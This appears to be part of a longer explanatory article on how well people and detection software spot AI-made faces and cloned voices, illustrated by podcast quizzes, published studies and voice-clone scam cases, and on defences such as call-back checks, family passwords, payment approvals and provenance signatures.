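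Stockley told this story more than 16 months before the appeal ruling, and the episode's title ends with "the judge loves it". The notes call the case "bizarre" but don't show whether he approved. He was already interested in the subject in August 2024, when he took Cluley "on an emotional roller coaster through the AI afterlife", with links to stories about simulations of dead relatives and a call for safeguards against unwanted "hauntings" by chatbots.

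Cluley returned to the subject in August 2025 with the journalist Jim Acosta's interview of an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in a school shooting. Oliver's family had made the avatar. As with Pelkey, grieving relatives supplied words that the dead person could not approve or correct, this time as part of a public argument about guns.

Lang is due to sentence Horcasitas again, this time without the video. Wales plans to read her brother's imagined statement aloud herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." A shorter sentence would not prove that the video had lengthened the first one, because Lang has already seen the video and now knows what the appeal court thinks of it.

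## Tests of whether fakes can be detected, and the protections that follow

In April 2025 Cluley brought a clone of his voice to the podcast for a game called "Cluley or Cloney", according to Cluley's *The AI Fix #46*. The name suggests that Stockley had to tell Cluley's real voice from the clone. Another listing of the episode, Cluley and Stockley's *AI can read minds now, and is your co-host a clone?*, links to ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, so Cluley probably used it to make the clone. Neither listing includes the rules, Stockley's answers or his reaction, and no transcript has been found.

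His score would be hard to interpret anyway. If Cluley played ten clips, someone guessing at random would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Stockley had also been talking to Cluley on the show for a year and knew that a clone was in the studio, so a low score would be more informative than a high one.

Familiarity with a voice does seem to help people spot a fake. Kagan's *I cloned my voice for a podcast* describes how a marketing writer cloned his voice with ElevenLabs, using two hours of old episodes. He sent the podcast to his editor, who asked if he was sick and then complained of odd spacing and intonation. But the editor knew his voice professionally and had a whole episode to judge, while Sharon Brightwell had only a sobbing voice on the phone.

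### A quiz about faces

A test Stockley took in February 2024, as a guest on Cluley's other podcast, is much better documented. In *Smashing Security podcast #357*, co-host Carole Theriault showed Stockley and Cluley five portraits from the New York Times and asked which were photographs and which were AI-generated. Stockley thought the first man was AI-generated, but he was real, and 86% of people had made the same mistake.

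Stockley seems to have talked himself out of the right answer on the third portrait, which was fake. He thought the woman looked AI-generated, but he was "getting the feel for where this is going" and guessed she was real. His total score is uncertain because the automatic transcript mixes up the speakers.

For the four portraits where Theriault gave figures, between 84% and 93% of people answered wrongly. Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so these faces were misleading, and the newspaper may well have picked them for that reason. Theriault offered another explanation, which researchers call hyperrealism. AI-made white faces tend to have average proportions, while people looking for fakes fixate on unusual features, so a real man with a misshapen ear can look more suspicious than an AI-made face.

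She added that more confident people were more likely to be wrong. Stockley replied that she was not the first person to tell him that.

### Hands, teeth and crowds

Stockley's best-known attempt to explain a fake's flaws was his story about the Will Smith concert crowd, in Cluley's *The AI Fix #67*. The story included a man with hands like feet. Image generators have long struggled with hands because fingers bend and overlap in so many ways. They also struggle with crowds, because each person occupies only a small patch of the picture.

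In late 2026, a mangled hand is still good evidence that software made or altered a picture. It doesn't prove that the whole scene is invented, because people also use AI to animate or sharpen genuine photographs. A normal hand is no longer much evidence that a picture is genuine, so checking the hands may leave someone worse off than not looking if finding five fingers on each makes them less suspicious.

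In a British study published in *Royal Society Open Science*, Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) tested how much training helps people pick out AI-generated faces. Untrained people with ordinary face-recognition ability identified only 31% of the fakes. Those given about five minutes of training on flaws such as strange hair and the wrong number of teeth identified 51%, which is clearly better but still only about what guessing would achieve. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, identified 41% without training and 64% with it.

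### Voices and moving pictures

Listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones in a 2025 test. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Nadine Lavan and colleagues played short recordings to volunteers, who judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human.

Both studies used software that is now more than a year old. A researcher who runs similar tests told the radio programme Science Friday that people do no better than chance at telling real still images from fake ones, and cannot tell a snippet of a cloned voice from the real person. In a nearly finished video study, people were doing slightly better than chance, but the researcher expected that advantage to disappear within six months. Lyu (2025) also wrote, in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, that voice cloning has passed the "indistinguishable threshold".

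Unlike laboratory volunteers, job interviewers usually don't know that they may be seeing or hearing a fake. In Cluley's *Smashing Security podcast #466*, from May 2026, Jake Moore of the security company ESET explained how his deepfake clone got a job offer after a video interview that had seemed normal. One success by a professional at a single company doesn't establish how often interviewers are fooled, but it shows that a fake can go undetected in a live conversation with people who have good reason to pay attention.

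### Detection software and its false alarms

Software might recognise fakes that people can't. When Theriault asked about tools for recognising AI-written text in the 2024 episode, Stockley said that AI output contains patterns another AI can find, and compared this with the averaged faces in the quiz. But he added, "let's hope our AI works better than their AI."

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) supports that worry. It tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media or that people had submitted to a detection service. The material comprised 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Free, openly available detectors had scored well on older academic collections, but on this material a standard measure of how well they separated fake from real fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors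 did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

This is probably because a detector learns to recognize the traces left by the generators that made the fakes in its training data. A new generator leaves different traces, and social media sites remove some traces when they compress files. Developers can retrain the detector on recent fakes, as the researchers did with some success, but they have to keep doing it.

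Even an accurate detector has trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1 phone call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real calls. In 100,000 calls, this happens:

| | Fake calls | Real calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

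Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. People who received about 50 false alarms for every correct one would soon ignore them all.

The same detector is far more useful on calls that are more likely to be fake. If a company ran it only on calls that ask for an urgent transfer to a new account, and 1 in 10 of those calls were fake, about 68% of the alarms would be correct. That is more than enough to justify holding a payment while somebody checks.

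### Stockley on proving who someone is

Stockley has said little in public about how people should protect themselves from deepfakes. In his 2023 ransomware article, he recommended using several defences together, but those protect computers. He has no known advice for families about cloned voices, and no known views on fraudulent adverts, labels or provenance data.

In the 2024 episode, Theriault observed that phones were coming to rely more on faces just as deepfakes made faces less trustworthy. Stockley wasn't worried. He said he couldn't log into Cluley's phone by holding up a photo, because Face ID, Apple's face-recognition system, is also designed to detect whether a real person is in front of it. He thought a decade of use had shown such checks to be "pretty reliable".

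He was probably right about a phone in someone's hand, which can measure the depth of a face. A company that checks identity over a video call has only the picture, and a criminal can replace the camera feed with a deepfake. Moore's job offer shows the risk of treating the two checks as equivalent.

Stockley also said that a passcode is "a yes/no answer", while a biometric check such as face recognition gives only a high probability that it's you. A parent trying to recognise a crying voice is also judging a probability, and the studies suggest that judgement is poor. The better protections against voice clones give an answer closer to a passcode's, such as calling the daughter's own phone to see whether she picks up.

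### Calling back

In the spring of 2026, Carol Colacicco of Meriden, Connecticut, answered a call from a number she didn't know. According to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* (2026), she heard what sounded like her daughter crying, and a man on the line made claims about her. Colacicco called her daughter directly, which exposed the scam before she had paid any of the $25,000 at stake.

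She had made a call-back check, which means ending a suspicious call and ringing the person on a number already known to be theirs. The quality of the fake doesn't matter, because the criminal can make the incoming call sound like anyone but doesn't control the daughter's phone. SANS's newsletter OUCH (2025) recommends the check for urgent voice calls, and suggests a phone call or email to confirm a doubtful video call.

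News 12's *Trumbull woman loses life savings after scammers use AI* (2023) describes another Connecticut mother, a retired nurse named Peggy Marcinko, who heard her daughter's voice crying for help. Someone claiming to be a police officer told her that her daughter had injured a pregnant woman in a crash, and Marcinko gave $15,000 to a driver. Two years later, Brightwell lost the same amount in Florida to almost the same story. Criminals evidently reuse scripts that work, so a family that has already heard this one has some protection.

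The check can fail in several ways. The daughter may be asleep or on a plane, and an unanswered phone makes the criminal's story more believable. Criminals can also prepare for the check by saying that the police have taken her phone, as they told Brightwell, or keep the victim too busy and frightened to try it. KISS 95-7's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (October 2026) reported that a mother had lost $5,400 to a kidnapping hoax that used a clone of her daughter's voice.

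The State of Connecticut's *Aggressive new grandparent scam reported in state* (2015) suggests using another phone or a computer to contact the relative while the caller is still on the line. It also tells people to listen to the voice and ask whether it sounds like their relative. That second check was sensible in 2015, but a cloned voice could now pass it and persuade a doubtful parent to pay.

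### Family passwords and second opinions

A family password is a word that relatives agree on in advance and ask for in an emergency. Malwarebytes, Stockley's employer, recommends that families have one, choose it in person and never write it in a message or post. Anyone who forgets the word can ask about an old memory that has never appeared on social media.

A family password works even when the relative's own phone can't be reached, so it complements the call-back check. But people forget passwords, especially when frightened, and a criminal can claim that the relative is too hurt to talk. A panicking parent may also give the word away by asking, "Is it 'pineapple'?" Fewer than one in five people in the company's 2026 survey had a family password.

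The company also tells people to get a second opinion before they pay, like the one Brightwell's grandson gave her. Criminals ask for secrecy to keep people from getting one.

Most of these measures would have done little for the woman who believed she was in love with Brad Pitt. She had no phone number she knew was his and shared no memories or passwords with the real actor. In a romance scam, a second opinion from a friend may be the only one of these measures that helps.

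### Checks on payments

Companies can require a second employee to approve any large transfer. Such a rule might have helped at Arup, but only if the approver had checked the request independently, rather than joining the same fake meeting or taking a colleague's word for it. The approver should ring the executive on a number from the company's own records. The rule also has to apply to the chief executive's secret and urgent deals, because criminals invent deals of that kind.

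Individuals have a weaker version of this check when bank staff ask about a large withdrawal. A scam alert from the Town of Cheshire, also in Connecticut, describes a victim who withdrew cash twice to free her grandson. A bank employee questioned her both times, but the scammers had warned her to expect questions and told her to say she was buying him a car. She called her grandson only after the second payment.

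The employee did the right thing, but asking a question doesn't help when the customer has decided to lie. A compulsory delay might work better, because it gives the customer time to talk to somebody else and doesn't depend on honest answers. It would also slow down some people with real emergencies.

### What phone makers and platforms can do

Some phones can now warn their owners during a suspicious call. Google's version looks for typical scam patterns in the conversation. This approach suits voice clones well, since a demand for cash bail and secrecy is suspicious however good the voice is. But here too, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because nearly all calls are innocent. Criminals can also move the victim to another app or device where the warning doesn't work.

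Voice-cloning companies could refuse to copy people's voices without their consent. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking said that ElevenLabs made an instant clone from about a minute of audio if the user ticked a box to say that the speaker had agreed, a safeguard the host laughed at. For its professional clones, the company required the speaker to read out a phrase, which it compared with the recordings. That would stop most impostors, but strict rules at one company mainly send criminals to rival programs, many of which had no controls at all, according to the guest.

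Social media companies can remove fraudulent adverts, which matters most for investment scams. One removal can protect thousands of people without any of them having to recognise the fake celebrity. But a criminal can upload a slightly different advert from a new account within minutes. Checking advertisers' identities before accepting their money would be harder to evade than deleting adverts afterwards.

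Labels depend on the honesty of whoever makes the fake, so they are of little use against fraud. Provenance data is a more ambitious protection. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has since altered the file. Lyu sees more promise in this than in training people to look for flaws.

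Signed data about a file's origin can prove where a genuine news photograph came from, but it can't expose a fake by itself. Many real files lack this data because the camera never added it or a website stripped it out, so its absence means very little. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a scene is real, since someone can point a signing camera at a screen. An ordinary phone call has no signed file to check, so this method doesn't help the families in Connecticut, Florida and California.

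### Why several defences may fail together

The idea behind Stockley's 2023 list, that several imperfect defences are better than one, also applies to fraud. If a call-back check stopped 80% of scam calls and a bank's questions stopped half of the rest, only 10% would succeed.

That sum holds only if the bank's questions work as well on people who skipped the call-back as on anyone else, and they probably don't. In the Cheshire case, the same lie defeated both defences because the victim believed the caller completely, so she neither rang her grandson nor told the bank employee the truth. Additional layers help most when they don't rely on the deceived person becoming suspicious, as with an independent approver at work or a delay on large withdrawals.
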